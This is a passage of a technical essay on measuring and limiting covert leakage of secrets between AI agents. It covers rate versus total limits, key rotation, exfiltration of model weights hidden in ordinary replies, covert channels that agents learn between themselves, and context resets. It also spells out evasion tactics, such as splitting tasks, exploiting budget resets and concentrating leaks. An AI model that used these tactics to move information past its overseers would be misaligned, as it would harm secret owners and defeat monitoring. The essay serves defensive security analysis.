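| 1 | 2.0% | 19 |
| 3 | 21.3% | 94 |
| 5 | 23.0% | 8 |
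| 10 | 25.0% | 4 |
| 20 | 32.1% | 7 |

Of all first disclosures, 188 (60.5%) came in turns 1 to 3, so the researchers call disclosure front-loaded and see no sustained accumulation. If every turn had carried the same risk, most first disclosures would have come after turn 3. For open disclosures in ordinary work, this is evidence against steady growth.

The timing may partly depend on the script, though. The researchers assigned each turn after the opening task to one of eight types. The value was disclosed in 26% of the turns designed as confirmation probes, compared with 0.9% to 2.7% for each of the other types. Placing the confirmation probes elsewhere in the script might have produced a different curve.

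*Loose Lips* (2026) found a similar pattern in conversations of six turns. For almost every model, the leakage rate per turn peaked in the first one or two turns and then fell. Yet the full conversations leaked up to three times as much distinct information as the first turn alone. The leakage rate of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, rose from 0.016 in one-turn conversations to 0.049 in six-turn ones. A test needs to report both the rate per turn and the total, because the total can grow even as the rate falls.

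*Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (2026), which tests how much training data a model gives away over ten turns, does report both. It runs 200 conversations in each setting and counts each disclosed item only once in the running total. It also excludes anything already in the model's input on that turn, so repeating that text doesn't count as a new leak.

None of these counts would detect the sender in the running example, because it never states any part of the key. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* includes one test for subtler signals. The researchers took 244 pairs of runs in which neither run had disclosed the value, and described each run by 33 structural features that excluded the value itself. They trained a simple classifier to tell which run in each pair was which. Its accuracy was 50.2% at turn 1, rose to 56.6% at turn 5, and fell back to 50.0% at turn 20. The advantage at turn 5 disappeared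 when they shuffled the labels, so it was unlikely to be luck.

It was probably not a leak either. The researchers always generated the two runs in each pair in the same order, so the classifier may have detected the order rather than the protected value. They treat the result as confounded and say a proper test would need a random order or repeated runs. The false signal was larger than the five-point advantage in the running example, so even a small design flaw can matter a lot at this scale.

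The 50.0% at turn 20 doesn't rule out a weak signal. For 488 runs, the test-size rule allows for an undetected advantage of at least 5.5 points, and more if the two runs in a pair aren't independent. The classifier also used only 33 summary features, so it couldn't have detected a signal in the choice of words.

The researchers also checked whether anyone could reconstruct a value from messages that didn't disclose it, either within one channel or by combining two channels or two agents' views. They examined 179,098 cases and confirmed no reconstructions. The language model used as a judge had flagged 550, but manual checks rejected them all, often because the judge had picked up a wrong value or because one agent already had the true value. This is good evidence against easy reconstruction in these scenarios, but it doesn't test a code spread over thousands of messages. The false reports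 also show that testers should check a model's judgements before counting them as leaks.

### An attacker that adapts over four rounds

In a real exchange the receiver may ask follow-up questions that depend on earlier answers, which a fixed script can't test. *Selection-Invariant Communication Compilers for Privacy-Aware Multi-Agent LLM Workflows* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that writes each question after reading the transcript so far and tries to name the sender's private information after four rounds. In one scenario, an agent in a personnel department asks for an employee's case to be routed without revealing that the employee depends on a visa.

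Their measure, excess gain, is the attacker's accuracy with the transcript minus its accuracy using only what it knew before the first message. That earlier accuracy is a good baseline for testing any agent whose task is partly public, because without it a tester would blame the sender for facts the receiver could have inferred anyway.

Across 600 cases, messages with the explicit private labels removed gave a cumulative excess gain of 49 points, because related facts such as a renewal deadline still pointed to the answer. Telling the sender to share only the minimum necessary reduced the gain to 34 points. Contextualized Privacy Defense, a published defence, reduced it to 16.

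The compiler in the title reduced it to zero. The compiler chooses the form of each message using only public information, then fills in fields the receiver is allowed to see. Xu and colleagues designed it to close a gap that tests of individual messages miss. They also built a selector that chose among acceptable messages by ranking how much each would leak. In a test with single messages, an attacker still gained 22.5 points because the selector's choice depended on the private information.

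Like any other result at chance, the zero does not rule out a small leak. Even if the baseline is known exactly, a result from 600 cases is consistent with an advantage of about five points over the four rounds. In the single-message test with one of the attackers, Llama-3-8B, the 95% confidence interval for the compiler ran from −3.9 to +3.9 points over 900 cases. For a binary secret, a true advantage of 3.9 points per message would leak about 44 bits over 10,000 messages.

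The attacker may not have been very strong either. It recovered the private information from the compiler's messages in 4% of cases, and Xu and colleagues attribute those successes to information that was already public. But their controlled scenarios have four possible answers in each field of work, so a blind guess would be right 25% of the time. If the adaptive test used the same scenarios, the attacker must have been scored more strictly or guessed badly.

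The accompanying proof is a better reason to trust the compiler. If the form of a message depends only on public inputs and independent random choices, and its fields contain only authorised values, the message reveals nothing beyond those values. When this holds for every message given the earlier ones, the total leakage is zero for any number of messages. The proof doesn't cover timing, or private facts that can be inferred from the authorised values.

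Given the proof, experiments only need to check that the software meets the proof's conditions. Xu and colleagues ran the compiler on 100 tasks in a working agent system and saw no failures. By their calculation, the failure rate could still be as high as 2.95%. If a failure could expose the whole 128-bit key, the average leak could be up to 3.8 bits per task. They describe the experiment as a check that the compiler works inside a running system, rather than a test of long deployments.

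## Choosing between a limit on the rate and a limit on the total

An owner who knows roughly how much of a secret each message leaks can limit either the rate or the total. A rate limit caps the bits leaked per message, hour or other unit, but the total keeps growing for as long as the exchange lasts. A total limit caps the sum over the life of the secret. Rates are easier to measure and enforce, and government standards for secure computers relied on them in the 1980s. But a rate limit protects a secret only if the secret expires, or the owner replaces it, before enough has leaked to do harm.

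### Official limits in bits per second

In 1985 the US Department of Defense adopted criteria for rating secure computer systems, nicknamed the Orange Book. One chapter, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, classes a channel as "high" bandwidth if it exceeds 100 bits per second, roughly the speed of many computer terminals at the time. It considers channels below one bit per second acceptable in most settings, because closing them could badly slow the system for legitimate users. It also recommends that administrators be able to audit, where possible, any channel that may exceed one bit in ten seconds.

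The Orange Book accepts a rate of one bit per second, or 86,400 bits a day. At that rate a 128-bit key leaks in just over two minutes, and at the audit threshold it leaks in 21 minutes. The sender in the running example, at 1,000 messages a day, leaks 7.2 bits a day. This is about 12,000 times slower than the accepted rate, but the sender could still leak the whole key within three weeks.

According to the National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993), the two lower thresholds reflect a judgement about performance and "are not justified based on any specific policy". The right limit depends on what the system protects. The guide gives two examples. In one, a system generates 64-bit encryption keys that last for an eight-hour login session. At 0.1 bits per second, a key leaks in under 11 minutes, so the Center suggests a limit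 of about 0.002 bits per second, at which a full key takes at least eight hours to leak. In the other, a system holds up to 10,000 satellite images of crops. A channel of 10,000 bits per second could leak 18 images an hour, less than 0.2% of the archive, which the Center considers a negligible threat.

Both limits look too high. A receiver that can try 2⁴⁸ candidate keys needs only 16 of the 64 bits, and at 0.002 bits per second it gets them in a little over two hours. The archive calculation assumes that no single image matters much, but the Center adds that information about the source of the images may be more sensitive and need separate handling. A channel that can carry 18 images an hour could leak that information almost at once.

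### Short messages

In *Covert Channels*, Moskowitz and Kang (1994) objected to judging a channel by its capacity alone, because capacity describes what a channel can carry in the long run and a short secret may leak sooner. Their example is a noiseless channel that slows down with use. The first bit takes one tick of the clock, the second two, the third four, and so on. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the average rate falls towards zero and the capacity is exactly zero. Yet the first four bits arrive without error in 15 ticks.

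If a tick is a millisecond, the channel takes about 17 minutes to send 20 bits, enough to identify one item out of a million. Sending a 128-bit key would take far longer than the age of the universe. The channel therefore threatens the shorter secret but not the key. Moskowitz and Kang also mention a channel that carries 100 bits in its first tick and only noise afterwards. It too has zero capacity.

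Moskowitz and Kang propose a small message criterion to use alongside capacity. The owner decides which combinations of length (n bits), leak time and fidelity are tolerable for a short message. The criterion can be stricter for more sensitive secrets. Moskowitz and Kang don't supply any thresholds, so the owner has to set them.

In the running example, one entry on that form would be a yes/no answer. At 1,000 messages a day, the 540 messages needed for a 99% reliable majority vote take 13 hours. An owner who saw only the rate, 7.2 bits a day, could easily miss this.

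Lowering the rate can also slow down legitimate work. Moskowitz and Kang analyse a database in which users at several security levels must all approve an update, and one high-level user leaks information by choosing when to refuse. The system can obscure the signal by making users refuse at random. By their formulas, with 15 users and a 10% chance of random refusal for each, the leak falls from one bit per attempt to about 0.15, but an ordinary update needs almost five attempts on average instead of one. A total budget causes no such delay, but when it runs out, the owner has to stop the exchange or change the secret.

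### When a rate is enough

Let r be the leak per day, L the number of days for which the secret remains valuable, and h the number of bits that would do harm. A rate limit is enough if

rL < h.

A rate limit with a deadline also limits the total, because at most rL can leak before the deadline. Without a deadline, L keeps growing, and rL eventually exceeds any h, however small r is. The owner of a secret that lasts indefinitely therefore has to limit the total directly.

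L is often the hardest value to determine. Changing a login password ends its life because the old password no longer opens anything, but changing an encryption key protects only later messages. If the receiver has recorded earlier messages, the old key still decrypts them, so its life lasts as long as their contents matter. This is a further problem with the Center's eight-hour key, which may remain worth stealing long after the login session ends.

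| Secret | When it stops mattering | Suitable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Login password | When the owner changes it | A rate, with a replacement date |
| Key to recorded messages | When their contents stop mattering | A total, unless that date is close |
| Decision due on Friday | When someone announces it | A total for the time until Friday |
| Patient's diagnosis | Possibly never | A total |

The limit on the total leak has to be very small when the secret is a diagnosis. Suppose the diagnosis is a yes/no fact, the receiver starts with even odds, and the owner wants to keep the receiver's accuracy below 55%. The total leak must then stay below 0.0072 bits for as long as the diagnosis is private. One message from the running example would be enough to reach that limit.

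A rate limit can still be useful alongside a limit on the total. If an agent can use up that total in a minute, nobody has time to investigate. An hourly limit makes the same total last longer and gives people a chance to intervene.

### How often to replace the key

Suppose the key has K bits and the receiver can find the last g bits by trying every possibility. If r bits leak per day, the average leak reaches the danger point after

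T = (K − g)/r days.

At 7.2 bits a day with no searching, T is about 18 days for the 128-bit key. If the receiver can search the last 48 bits, it needs only 80 from the messages, and T falls to about 11 days. The search covers about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ candidates, which takes roughly three days at a billion guesses a second. The receiver also needs a way to test guesses offline, such as a file encrypted with the key. If it can only test them on a server that locks the account after a few wrong attempts, g is close to zero.

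A longer key helps more than proportionately, because g stays the same. With 256 bits, T rises from 11 days to 29.

But T is the point where the *average* leak becomes dangerous, so a prudent owner would replace the key sooner. If each message is a separate hint that is right 55% of the time, a sender with a good code could give the receiver a better than even chance of finding the key by day 11. To keep that chance to about 1%, the owner would have to replace the key after about 6,500 messages, or about six days, by the same approximation that gave 45 reliable bits in 10,000 messages.

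An owner who knows only the average leak needs a much stricter limit. For the receiver to have a chance p of finding the key within 2⁴⁸ tries, the messages must leak at least 80p − H(p) bits on average, where H(p) is the uncertainty of an event with probability p. For a 1% chance this is 0.72 bits, and 100 messages can leak that much.

| Reason to replace the key | Messages | Time at 1,000 a day |
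|---|---|---|
| The average leak reaches 128 bits | 17,700 | 18 days |
| The average leak reaches 80 bits and the receiver searches for the rest | 11,100 | 11 days |
| Separate 55% hints give the receiver a 1% chance, with the same search | about 6,500 | 6 days |
| An unknown pattern of leakage could give the same 1% chance | about 100 | 2.4 hours |

The last row allows for a sender that usually leaks nothing and occasionally reveals 80 bits at once. At 7.2 bits a day, such a sender can give away roughly 35 keys a year. Replacing keys more often won't reduce that number much, but it shortens how long each stolen key works. With 2.4-hour keys, 35 thefts would expose the system for less than 1% of the year.

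These periods also assume that the owner chooses each new key independently and delivers it by a route the receiver can't see. If the owner derives the new key from the old one with a simple formula, everything that has leaked about the old key still helps the receiver work out the new one.

### Keys that tolerate continual leakage

Cryptographers have designed systems in which the secret changes without other users having to change anything. *Cryptography Against Continuous Memory Attacks*, by Dodis, Haralambiev and colleagues, and *Overcoming the Hole in the Bucket*, by Brakerski, Kalai and colleagues, did this in 2010 for public-key cryptography, in which each secret key has a matching public key that anyone may know. In both, many secret keys fit the same public key. The holder periodically uses fresh random numbers to replace the secret key and erases the old one. In each period, an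 attacker may learn whatever it chooses about the memory, up to a limited number of bits, and the number of periods is unlimited.

This is a rate limit with a proof. Each leak concerns a different version of the key, and under the papers' assumptions the attacker can't combine them into a working key. The permitted rate can be high. Under one of their assumptions, Brakerski and colleagues allow an attacker to learn almost the whole secret key in every period, although they permit far less leakage during the swap.

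The proof assumes that old versions of the key are erased, which is hard to guarantee when an agent holds the key. Every old version still works with the public key, so a sender that kept a copy of one could leak it in pieces over many periods, and the periodic swap would achieve nothing. (Clearing an agent's memory raises the same problem, since some information may survive.) An agent with access to the key could also leak the contents of the messages it decrypts. It would be safer to keep the key in a separate component that does the decryption or signing, so that the agent never has the key.

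### Budgets that renew

Differential privacy has a counterpart to replacing a key. *Differentially Private Event Sequences over Infinite Streams* (Kellaris, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2014) considers a service that publishes statistics indefinitely, such as the number of people at each location every hour. Any fixed limit on the total privacy loss would eventually be used up, so the paper instead limits the loss over any w successive time steps to ε. As time passes, earlier releases drop out of the window and stop counting toward the limit, which makes room for new ones.

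A limit of ε on the privacy loss in each window protects any sequence of events that fits within the window, such as one day's movements if the window is 24 hours long. It gives much less protection to a fact that shows up in every window, such as where a person lives. Over 100 successive windows, the bound on what the releases reveal about the person's address can reach 100ε.

The window has to slide because a sender can exploit a budget that resets at fixed times. If the budget renews at midnight, the sender can use one day's allowance just before midnight and the next day's just after. In the running example, 14.4 bits could then leak within minutes. A key that serves for 11 days can also span 12 calendar days, which lets the sender use 12 allowances and leak 87 bits instead of 80. Applying the limit to every 11-day period holds the total for each key to 80 bits.

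Apple's early use of differential privacy drew criticism because its privacy budget renewed every day. In *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017), Tang, Korolova and colleagues examined how Apple's computers reported things like emoji use and newly typed words. Each piece of data had a privacy loss (ε) of 1 or 2, but the system allowed a total of up to 16 a day across four uses. The possible total was therefore 16 times the number of days since the user had opted in, or 480 after 30 days.

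An ε of 16 already allows the odds to shift by a factor of almost nine million. How much the sum matters in practice depends on whether someone can link one person's reports from different days, and on whether the reports concern something stable, such as a language or a habit. Both conditions hold in the running example, because the receiver can link all the sender's messages and the key stays the same until its owner replaces it.

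### A total that grows more slowly than time

A middle option between a constant rate and a fixed total is to make the leak slow down as the exchange continues. Askarov, Zhang and Myers (2010), in *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels*, do this for the timing of a program's outputs. A component called a mitigator sits between the program and the outside world and delays the outputs so that their timing carries only a bounded amount of information. They report that such mitigators can meet any given bound, though they reduce performance.

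A simple version shows why the total can grow slowly. The mitigator releases one message a minute and holds back any that are ready early. As long as a message is ready each time, the timing follows the schedule and reveals nothing. If no message is ready when one is due, the mitigator switches to a schedule with twice the interval. The timing therefore reveals only when these misses occurred.

A year has 525,600 minutes, so it takes about 19 bits to specify the minute of one miss. Each miss doubles the wait before the next one can happen, so there can be at most 19 misses in the year. The timing can therefore leak at most about 19 × 19 = 361 bits. Over ten years, the limit is 22 misses of about 22 bits each, or roughly 490 bits. That is only about a third more than the limit for one year, whereas a leak of one bit per minute would total more than five million bits over the same ten years.

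A total that grows slowly can still be large enough to expose a particular secret. In this scheme, most of the permitted leak comes early, and the bound passes 128 bits in just over two days. The owner can cap the year's total at about 57 bits by stopping the exchange at the third missed deadline, but an innocent sender might miss three deadlines too. Even without a stop, the delays are severe. After ten misses, the mitigator releases one message every 17 hours.

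The scheme also covers only timing. The words in each message need a separate limit, and the owner has to add the two to get a limit on the total.

### A secret too large to leak slowly

The weights of a large language model, the numbers that training produces, can take up a terabyte. Slowing the leak alone protects a secret of this size. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who has taken control of a server that runs a model. The attacker hides pieces of the weights in ordinary replies to users, and an accomplice collects them.

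One defence relies on a language model's seed, a number that fixes its random choices in advance. The provider logs each prompt, reply and seed, and a separate trusted machine repeats a random sample of the work. With the same seed, an honest server should choose nearly the same tokens. Small rounding differences make more than one token plausible at only about 2% of positions, so a server that encodes much data in its choices will produce tokens that rounding can't account for. To reduce the risk of detection, the attacker has to stay within the normal variation and leak slowly.

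Rinberg and colleagues prove limits on the slow option under different assumptions:

- When the accomplice also knows the seed, a reply of ℓ tokens can carry at most ℓτ bits, where τ is the detection threshold in bits per token.
- When the accomplice doesn't know the seed and the attacker has only a limited amount of computation to search for convenient replies, the limit is just above p · log₂ q bits per token. Here p is the share of positions with a choice and q is the number of acceptable tokens at each. With their estimates of 2% and two tokens, this comes to about 0.02 bits.
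- The strictest version also makes the server commit to each token before it learns the randomness for the next. The printed formula gives 0.86 bits per token for the same estimates, which is weaker than the previous bound and probably a slip. If the positions without a choice act as random noise, as the proof describes, the standard capacity formula gives about 0.0003 bits.

The last two limits assume, as a simplification, that choices arise independently. Rinberg and colleagues warn that an attacker might find prompts with more choices.

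The paper's experiments used four open models to generate replies to 500 real user prompts, then counted how many tokens the check would accept at each position. This count sets an upper limit on how much any encoding method could hide, including methods the experiments didn't test. On the largest model, Qwen3-30B, less than 0.5% of the data sent could carry hidden information, which would slow a theft by more than 200 times. Stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out about a terabyte each day would take over 200 days instead of one. The paper gives the false-positive rate as below 1% in one place and as 0.01% in another, a difference that could greatly change how many false alarms someone has to investigate.

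Whether 200 days is long enough depends on how quickly the model loses its value. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that a model that takes months or years to leak may no longer be worth having. But an attacker may not need a perfect copy. Developers often compress weights to a quarter of their original size with little loss of quality, and an attacker who did the same would need about 50 days.

The same limit would not protect a key. Half a percent of a terabyte a day is five gigabytes, enough for about 300 million 128-bit keys. At 0.02 bits per token, a key could leak in 6,400 tokens, which is a few long replies. The owner can judge a vendor's "200-fold reduction" only by comparing the remaining leak with the size of the secret.

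### Bits per what?

A limit per message doesn't restrict the total if the sender decides how many messages to send. At 1,000 messages a day, the owner in the running example has 11 days before the average total leak reaches 80 bits. If the agents exchange 10,000 a day, the time falls to about 27 hours, although each message still meets its limit.

An agent can get around a limit per token or per task by producing more tokens or tasks. At 0.02 bits per token, a reply of 100 tokens can carry two bits and a reply of 1,000 tokens can carry 20. An agent that manages others can split one task into ten smaller ones and get ten allowances. A limit per hour is harder to get around, because an agent can't create more hours, and it is easy to compare with the lifetime of a key. To enforce it, the owner needs a bound on the leak per message and a cap on the number of messages per hour.

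Moskowitz and Kang point out that when signals take different lengths of time, capacity per use can't be converted to capacity per unit of time by multiplying by a fixed factor. Suppose a sender can choose between a signal that takes one second and another that takes ten. Using both equally often sends the most information per signal, one bit, at a rate of 0.18 bits per second. Using the quick signal more often sends less per signal but raises the rate to 0.26 bits per second. A tester who measured the leak per message and multiplied by the usual number of messages per hour would underestimate the hourly leak by about 30%.

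Even an hourly limit fails if it applies to each agent separately. If 100 agents hold the same key and each leaks 7.2 bits a day to receivers that can compare notes, the total can reach 80 bits in under three hours. Rinberg and colleagues describe the same problem with 10,000 servers, each of which leaks one ten-thousandth of a model. In 1993, the National Computer Security Center advised adding up the rates of channels that operate in parallel when assessing a threat. The Orange Book neither required nor recommended this, so a system whose channels each stayed under the threshold could still far exceed it in total.

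There may be no single right way to group the evidence when trying to detect a leak. Rinberg and colleagues note that an attacker could concentrate a leak in one user's replies, spread it over the first token of many users' replies, or use everything from one processor. Each pattern is easiest to see with a different grouping. A limit on leakage avoids this uncertainty because the owner can attach it to the secret. All agents that hold the secret then share one allowance, whichever servers they run on and whatever tasks they are doing. If the agents can't share a counter, the owner can divide the allowance among them in advance, giving each of 100 agents a hundredth.

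If an agent holds 100 keys and leaks 7.2 bits a day in total, the sender can use all 7.2 bits to reveal the most valuable key. Each key therefore needs a replacement date based on a leak of 7.2 bits a day, rather than an even share of 0.072 bits.

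## What context resets cap, and what they leave open

A key's owner can, instead of replacing the key, reset the receiver's context, which clears its memory of earlier messages. If the owner does this after every 100 messages and none of that memory survives, the receiver in the running example never holds more than 0.72 bits about the key, compared with up to 72 bits without resets.

An agent on a long task can rarely start again from nothing, so something such as a summary, a notes file or a shared store usually survives the reset. A few bits carried over this way reveal little of a 128-bit key, but one bit is enough to reveal the answer to a yes/no question.

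### The cap

Let M be the carry-over from the last reset, at most m bits long, and let Z₁, …, Z_L be the messages since then. By the chain rule,

I(S; M, Z₁, …, Z_L) = I(S; M) + Σ I(S; Zₜ | M, Z₁, …, Zₜ₋₁) ≤ m + L·b.

A record of m bits can carry at most m bits about the secret, however many messages went into it, so the first term is at most m. Each message after the reset adds at most b bits. The number of resets doesn't appear in the formula, so the cap is the same after a million messages as after a thousand.

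Here b has to hold for a receiver that has forgotten the earlier messages, and a bound that holds for a receiver with full memory may not. Suppose the sender reveals one bit of the key in its first message and repeats it in every later one. The repeats add nothing for a receiver that remembers the first message, so zero is a correct bound for each repeat. But a receiver that has just lost its memory learns the bit again from the next repeat. In the running example, 0.0072 bits is a correct bound for both receivers if the errors in the hints are independent, because no message can then add more than that to what a receiver already knows.

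A reset can also stop a leak that is split across messages. If the sender encodes one secret bit as the XOR of two random bits, sends them in separate messages, and a reset falls between the two, the receiver learns nothing about the secret from either message.

The cap applies to what the receiver holds at any one time, and the receiver may act before the next reset. If it needs only a yes/no answer, the 84% accuracy of a majority vote over 100 hints may be enough. The cap is also an average, so a single block can leak much more. A sender that reveals the whole key in about one block out of 180, and nothing in the others, leaks 0.72 bits per block on average. Over 100 blocks, the chance that at least one reveals the key is about 43%. If the receiver can use the key at once, resetting its context afterward does not help.

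### How much room ordinary carry-over has

Most agent systems compact the history rather than clear it, which means that a language model replaces it with a shorter summary. In *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), twelve models shrank agents' histories to about a tenth of their length. The average history ranged from 2,300 tokens early in coding tasks to 90,000 late in office-style tasks, so the summaries would have been roughly 230 to 9,000 tokens long. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry up to 16.6 bits.

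| Carry-over | Room (bits) |
|---|---|
| A yes/no flag | 1 |
| One of 16 routes | 4 |
| A message number up to 10,000 | 14 |
| A 230-token summary | about 3,800 |
| A 9,000-token summary | about 150,000 |

Ordinary prose uses only a small part of this room, but a bound can't rely on that, because a full 128-bit key fits in 32 characters. If the receiver may keep a free-text summary, m exceeds the length of the key, so the cap adds no restriction and the only remaining limit is the 72 bits for the whole exchange.

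### How little memory a slow leak needs

Limiting carry-over to a few bits may not stop a receiver from using weak hints. To settle a yes/no question from hints that are right 55% of the time, the receiver has to combine hundreds of them. A full record of those hints doesn't fit in four bits, but the receiver doesn't need one.

Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, worked out how well anyone can tell two random sources apart with a limited memory. In their model, the memory can be in one of k states, so a memory of B bits has k = 2^B. A fixed rule updates the state after each new observation. If the two answers are equally likely beforehand, the error after a very long run can't fall below

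P* = 1/(1 + γ^((k−1)/2)).

Here γ measures how strongly a single observation can favour one source over the other. For two coins that land heads 55% and 45% of the time, γ is (0.55/0.45)², or about 1.49.

A receiver with one bit of memory can't get its error below 45%, which is no better than going by the latest hint. With four bits, it can get its error arbitrarily close to 4.7%.

| Memory | Lowest possible error | Error of a plain counter |
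|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 45% | 45% |
| 2 bits | 35% | 40% |
| 3 bits | 20% | 31% |
| 4 bits | 4.7% | 17% |
| 5 bits | 0.2% | 3.9% |
| 6 bits | 0.0003% | 0.16% |

The plain counter in the last column moves up one step for each "yes" hint and down one for each "no", unless that would take it past either end. It answers "yes" if it is in the upper half of its range and "no" if it is in the lower half. After about a thousand hints, its error is close to the figure in the table.

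Hellman and Cover's rule improves on the plain counter by randomly discarding most of the hints that would move the counter away from either end. The counter therefore spends nearly all its time at the two ends, where the evidence is strongest. The less often it leaves an end, the lower its long-run error, but the longer it takes to correct an early mistake.

A receiver without random numbers loses little here. Hellman (1972), in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes*, proved that for any such problem a fixed number of extra bits makes up for the lack of randomness, whatever the size of the memory. One extra bit is enough in the example, since the plain five-bit counter has an error of 3.9%, below the 4.7% limit for four bits. The number of extra bits depends on the problem, and Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz show in *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Deterministic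 Finite-Memory Decision Rules* that a receiver without randomness can lose much more when one of the coins almost always lands the same way.

### When the memory limit fails

Hellman and Cover's limit applies only if the hints are independent and equally reliable throughout, and the receiver uses the same update rule at every step. An exchange between agents may not meet these conditions.

The second condition fails if the receiver can tell the time. Managoli and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing*, recall that three states are enough to make the error arbitrarily small when the rule may change from one step to the next. Two bits of memory provide four states, so the 35% limit in the table no longer applies. A receiver would need about 14 bits to count 10,000 messages itself, but timestamps and message numbers provide the count without using its memory,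 and new messages still carry them after a reset. Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2023) exclude such clocks from their survey, *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory*, because access to one makes the memory limit nearly meaningless.

Managoli and Prabhakaran also consider an adversary who chooses how reliable each observation is after seeing everything in the receiver's memory. In this example, their result means that even if an owner makes the hints' accuracy fluctuate, the receiver can still approach the same error as long as the accuracy never drops below 55%.

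A more serious problem is that the theorem limits the receiver's memory after every message, whereas a reset every 100 messages leaves the receiver with a full record of the current block. Suppose the receiver carries over one bit, its current answer, and replaces it with a block's majority answer only when at least 62 of the 100 hints agree. About one block in ten meets this threshold, and the majority in those blocks is right more than 99% of the time. After 100 blocks, the stored answer is right about 99.5% of the time, compared with 84% for a receiver that carries over nothing.

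The theorem gives only a long-run error, so an owner can't use it to work out how many messages are safe. Berg and colleagues don't know of any non-trivial problem for which anyone has fully worked out how memory trades off against the number of observations.

None of this weakens the cap for a large random secret. With four bits of carry-over and 100 messages between resets, the receiver holds at most 4.72 bits of the 128-bit key. The danger is to short secrets, such as a diagnosis or a decision, that fit entirely in the carry-over.

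### Sixty rounds with and without a history

Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Despite Instructions*, measured how much a receiver depends on its history. In each round, the sender held one of four equally likely values and was instructed to keep it secret. The receiver read one message and tried to name the value, which blind guessing would get right 25% of the time. Both agents then learned whether the guess was right. Each sender model played ten games of 60 rounds, with 16 further checks at the end of each game. The receiver was always OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

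| What the receiver kept | Sol as sender | GPT-5.6 Terra as sender |
|---|---|---|
| All 60 rounds | 98.8% | 96.2% |
| The latest eight rounds | 95.6% | 96.2% |
| Nothing | 26.2% | 26.9% |

The receiver got the same final messages in every row, but its ability to read them varied. The history contained what the receiver had learned about this sender's messages, but no evidence about the current secret, because the secret was new in each round.

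With 98.8% accuracy on four values, this channel carried at least 1.9 bits per message, about 260 times the 0.0072 bits in the running example. The experiment shows that two agents can learn a high-rate channel and that the receiver needs its history to use it, but not whether agents can build a channel that leaks a fraction of a bit per message.

A sliding window, which drops the oldest messages as new ones arrive, is a common substitute for a reset. It may never remove an old conclusion, because an agent can restate that conclusion in each new reply. Dineen and colleagues found that the receiver did almost as well with only the latest eight rounds as with all 60. However, they shortened the history only after the agents had finished learning, so their result doesn't show that a pair limited to eight rounds from the start would learn the channel.

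In their appendix, the researchers report the results of clearing only one agent's history. In these simpler games, the sender chose among four fixed messages, and each game lasted 24 rounds. They cleared the affected agent's history throughout, so it never had any.

| History | Sol to Sol (20 games) | Claude Sonnet 5 to Sol (30 games) |
|---|---|---|
| Both kept | 94.7% | 49.2% |
| Sender's cleared | 38.8% | 24.6% |
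| Receiver's cleared | 24.7% | 25.4% |

Clearing the receiver's context reduced accuracy to chance in both pairings, while clearing the sender's did so in only one. An owner who can reset only one agent should therefore reset the receiver.

A reset every 100 messages would do much less than this constant clearing. With both histories kept, the Sol pairs were right 53.8% of the time after eight rounds. Agents that learn this fast could rebuild the channel after each reset and use it for most of the next block. To limit a channel like this one, L would have to be a handful of messages.

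The fixed-message games also show that even a small carry-over can be damaging. Four messages can be matched one-to-one with four values in 24 ways, so a note of the right matching takes less than five bits. With that note, b could rise from almost nothing to as much as two bits per message. If the deployed receiver will keep notes, its owner has to include them when measuring b, because a test on a receiver with an empty memory will badly underestimate the leak.

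### What survives a reset

Clearing the context window, the text that a model reads before it writes its next reply, leaves many other places where information can remain.

- Summaries. *CompactionRL* (2026) trains agents that resume from a summary together with the most recent turns, which they keep exactly. *RECAP* (2026) notes that the effects of one compaction may reach later ones, so a detail that gets into the first summary may last for the whole task. According to *Beyond Compaction* (2026), nobody can detect a summary's errors from the summary alone, and a hint in its wording would probably be no easier to spot.
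- Notes and memory stores. The agent in *Remember When It Matters* (2026) keeps a permanent bank of user facts, tool results, evidence about procedures and unfinished goals. *Who Schedules Agent Memory?* (2026) describes a system with two such stores, one for the workspace and one global.
- Working files. Chen and colleagues restarted coding agents three-quarters of the way through a task with no history and no summary. Agents that found the half-finished code in place solved 71.9% of the tasks, while agents that started from the original code solved 15.6% with the same number of steps. Files can carry a great deal past a reset.
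- Model weights. If a developer trains the receiver on its old transcripts, it may retain information from them in its weights, which no context reset can clear.
- Actions already taken. An email, a purchase or a changed setting stays in the world, and a receiver with an empty memory can look it up. The receiver can also decide on the secret's basis before the reset and never need the secret again.
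- Outside parties. A tool provider or a second agent may keep the transcript. Old messages can also become readable later. Dineen and colleagues decoded messages from round four with a key fitted to the end of the game, and were right 9.7 percentage points more often than the receiver had been at the time. They used the true values to fit the key, which an outsider might not have.
- Shared conventions. Two copies of one model may agree without any history. In a separate experiment that openly allowed signalling, Dineen and colleagues asked senders and receivers independently to match 64 values with 64 sentences. They agreed 90.6% of the time, compared with 1.6% by chance. This amounts to about five bits in a single message, so a reset gives no protection against it.

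Models don't always agree without a history. On a list of four inspection sentences, agreement was 65%, and the receivers in the games that followed began at chance. In one game with Claude Opus 5 as sender, though, the receiver named 13 of 16 secret values without its history. An owner can check for this by testing the actual pair of models with both histories empty. If the pair already beats chance, the owner needs to lower b itself, for example with a fixed message format.

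### Designing a reset

The cap becomes useful when the owner decides what may survive instead of leaving it to the agents. This takes five steps.

1. List everything the receiver can read after a reset that it or the sender could have influenced before it. Planting a harmless marker before a reset and asking the receiver about it afterwards can expose a forgotten store, though a failure to find the marker proves little.
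2. Replace free text with a short form whose fields each have a fixed list of values, and add up the bits. A route (16 values), a stage (8 values) and a finished flag take 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 bits. If the agent may leave a field blank, "blank" counts as another value.
3. Have a trusted process, rather than the receiver, fill in the form and delete everything else.
4. Reset every receiver that can reach the others, along with the stores they share, at the same moment.
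5. Choose L from the budget. If the receiver may hold at most B bits about the secret at any time, then L = (B − m)/b.

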